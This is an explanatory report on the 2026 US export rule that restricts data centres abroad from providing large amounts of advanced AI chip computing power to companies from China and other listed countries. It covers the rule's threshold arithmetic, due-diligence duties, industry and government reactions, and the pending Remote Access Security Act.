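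In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the rule, BIS left its old opinion on cloud computing partly in place. It attached the new duty to the chips. A company needs a licence to export advanced AI chips, to send them on from one foreign country to another, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if it knows two things:

- The chips are going to a data centre that will provide more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure of chip power.
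- That computing power will go, directly or indirectly, to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a listed country.

The list consists of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, more than 20 in all, including China, Iran and North Korea. The rule applies wherever the data centre is. It covers a data centre in Norway that rents chips to a company from Shenzhen, but not one that rents to a German company. BIS decides on applications case by case, so the rule does not ban these rentals outright.

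Suppose Yodo, an imaginary company in Osaka, orders 2,000 chips from a server maker in Taiwan. If Yodo has already promised 1,000 of them to a Chinese company, and the server maker knows this, the server maker needs a licence before it ships. If Yodo has only Japanese customers, this part of the rule does not apply to the sale. But if Yodo signs a contract with the Chinese company a year later, Yodo itself needs a licence. A company that bought the chips second-hand from Yodo would also need a licence to sign such a contract, even if it had never dealt with the server maker.

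Yodo could try to stay under the limit by splitting the Chinese customer's chips between two buildings. BIS therefore adds up the computing power of "linked data centres". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as sites networked to operate as one, sharing resources, balancing workloads and copying data. The firm advised operators with several sites to check whether BIS might count them together and to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

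Data centres that already provided this much computing power to companies from listed countries have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise they must stop or "face future export restrictions", a serious threat to a business that depends on new chips every year or two.

BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products for an online shop or posts for a social media feed, because it did not consider them a comparable threat. This spares some Chinese shopping and video companies, but a data centre that relies on the exemption has to know what its customer is running, because the customer could switch the same chips from recommending products to training a language model.

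The rule also now requires companies to get a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final customers are, because BIS thinks chips sent there are unusually likely to end up elsewhere. Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports, which Stan (2026) describes as monthly in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. BIS also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and stricter licensing.

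### How much computing 12,000,000 TPP is

TPP combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers

Nvidia's H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. It is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, but they are half as long, so the TPP is the same. The limit in H100s is therefore

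12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Newer chips reach the limit sooner. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 330 of them would be enough.

The safety researchers' threshold of 10²⁶ operations measured the total work in a training run. TPP measures how much computing power a customer has at any one time. On Heim and Egan's assumption that chips reach 40% of their top speed, 760 H100s perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ useful operations a second, so they would need

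10²⁶ ÷ (3 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁸ seconds

or a little over ten years, to reach 10²⁶. Training with 8-bit numbers might halve that, which is still far too long for a model that has to compete with newer ones.

The new limit is thus much stricter than the safety researchers' threshold. At $5 per chip-hour, renting 760 H100s costs about $33 million a year, compared with $350 million for a run of 10²⁶ operations. A customer that rents them for one day spends about $91,000 but has the same computing power that day as one that rents them all year.

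BIS set the limit so low because it wanted to restrict running advanced models as well as training them. It mentioned weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation as possible uses of these models. A company that has copied or downloaded a finished model can skip the giant training run but still needs chips to run the model for many users.

Even so, a Chinese company can do a good deal below the limit. With 760 H100s, it could train a model of 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10²⁴ operations, in less than eight months. It might also rent 700 chips from each of ten providers whose data centres are not connected. This would work poorly for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but much better for running a finished model, because each data centre could answer its own share of the questions.

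Morrison Foerster named the threshold and the method of adding up computing power as two of the main subjects on which companies should comment. The method matters to small providers because they may have to combine the computing power of all their Chinese customers. Eight companies with 100 H100s each would exceed the limit as a group, though none comes near it alone.

### What a provider has to find out

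According to BIS's summary, the rule requires data centres, foreign chip factories and chip exporters to "perform robust due diligence on their customers", including on any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the listed countries. Unlike the 2024 proposal, neither the summary nor BIS's outline of the new licence requirement lists personal details that a provider must collect. BIS describes what providers must establish but leaves much of the method to them.

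A data centre abroad with a large new customer therefore has to find out where the customer has its headquarters, which company is its ultimate parent, and where that parent has its headquarters. If the customer is a reseller, the data centre has to find out the same about the companies that get access through it, because the rule also covers indirect access. It must also track how much computing power these companies use across its linked sites, and repeat the checks when a customer changes owners or plans.

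A company that deliberately avoids finding something out can still count as knowing it, as it could under the 2024 proposal. A data centre that rents 1,000 chips to a two-month-old company in Singapore without asking who owns it could therefore have trouble defending itself.

| | 2024 proposal | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Help investigators trace foreign hackers, and report some large AI training runs | Keep large amounts of advanced computing power from companies in listed countries |
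| Who checks | American cloud companies and their foreign resellers | Chip suppliers and data centres abroad, whatever their nationality |
| Customers of concern | All foreign customers, including users of free trials | Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a listed country |
| Minimum size | None for identity checks | More than 12,000,000 TPP |
| Main information | Name, address, payment details, internet addresses and beneficial owners | Headquarters, ultimate parent, ownership and control |
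| Result | The provider keeps a record | The supplier or data centre gets a licence or does not provide the service |

The 2024 proposal and the 2026 rule would treat the same customer differently. Suppose Mei, a Chinese citizen living in Singapore, owns and runs an AI company there that has no parent company. The 2024 proposal would have required an American provider to verify her identity because she is a foreign owner. Under the 2026 rule, her nationality alone doesn't make the company Chinese. But if she sells it to a group in Shenzhen, a data centre that rents it 1,000 chips needs a licence, even if all the company's staff are Singaporean and no one has identified them.

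Most of the 2024 privacy objections have little force against a rule that exempts small customers. A provider can often trace a corporate group through company registers without copying anyone's passport. This is harder where companies can hide their owners, and a provider there may still ask for personal documents. A business can also move its head office from Shenzhen to Singapore while the same people keep running it from Shenzhen.

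The rule also does much less than the safety researchers wanted. An American or French company could train a model in Norway, however dangerous, without any of these checks applying, because the checks depend on the customer's nationality and not on what it is building.

### Sellers refuse Chinese tenants altogether

Some companies quickly went further than the rule. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) relays a CNBC report that sellers of Nvidia chips had told neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) that they would not supply them if any of the capacity would go to Chinese companies. Nvidia's own policy had been to refuse customers that rented more than half their chips to Chinese companies. CNBC relied on two unnamed sources, and neither Nvidia nor the Commerce Department immediately replied to it.

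Such a refusal makes commercial sense. The rule lets a Chinese company use up to 12,000,000 TPP without a licence, but a seller can't easily monitor how much each tenant in a distant data centre uses. Refusing a customer loses the seller one order, but accepting the wrong one may lead to prosecution. For much the same reason, banks close the accounts of customers who are expensive to check. A Chinese university spin-off that wants 50 chips may therefore lose access that BIS never meant to take away.

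Shipments slowed as well. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries that now need licences, and that Dell and Supermicro told customers there they could not deliver existing orders. Banks had reportedly put loans for related projects on hold. In the week after the rule took effect, owners offered thousands of Nvidia's B300 chips for resale, many of them originally meant for data centres with Chinese tenants. Data centres in Asia began to look for American customers. The rent for a B300 had fallen by about 7% in a month, but part of that month came before the rule, so other causes may have contributed.

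Governments also reacted. China threatened countermeasures, and Tan reported on 24 November that Malaysia was preparing to warn its data centre operators about companies on US blacklists. The warning might help careful operators, but a blacklist won't show them that an unlisted company has a Chinese parent.

### Objections from lawyers and analysts

BIS said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS will have to interpret and enforce a text that it has publicly attributed to others, though the authorship doesn't make the rule wrong.

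Companies also had no chance to point out problems before the rule bound them. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the Commerce Department relied on a 2018 export control law to skip the usual notice and comment. Advance warning would have given Chinese companies time to rush through new contracts. That is a fair reason for haste, but a weaker one for leaving data centres unsure how to count their computing power.

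In the rule, BIS makes claims about whether earlier data centres that served Chinese companies were legal. Morrison Foerster called these claims "contestable". Companies that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions would have good reason to complain if BIS treated their old contracts as violations.

The largest gap is in the United States, where a Chinese company may still build a data centre and use it from abroad, as Nanos and colleagues point out. The November rule covers chips that leave the country or change hands outside it, so it doesn't apply to those that stay in the country. The 2024 proposal would have made American cloud companies identify foreign customers who rented such chips, but it would not have limited how much those customers could rent.

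### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that could close this gap. The House of Representatives passed an earlier version in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House passed a revised version on 12 January 2026. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that the bill would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled technology through the internet or the cloud. BIS could then act even if no chip crosses a border.

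The Senate version has two Republican and two Democratic sponsors, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. But on 4 December 2026, Nanos and colleagues still listed the bill among legislation to come. The Carnegie Endowment had reported in May that industry groups opposed it and that foreign governments were wary of giving the US such broad power over a service that crosses borders.

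The bill would mainly give BIS authority, and BIS would then have to write the detailed rules. The Institute for Security and Technology expects these to include more know-your-customer checks, and Mondaq's article recommends that cloud companies prepare to verify their customers. The new power would apply to remote access by foreigners, so American providers would again have to work out which customers are foreign. They told the Commerce Department in 2024 that they had no good way to do this.
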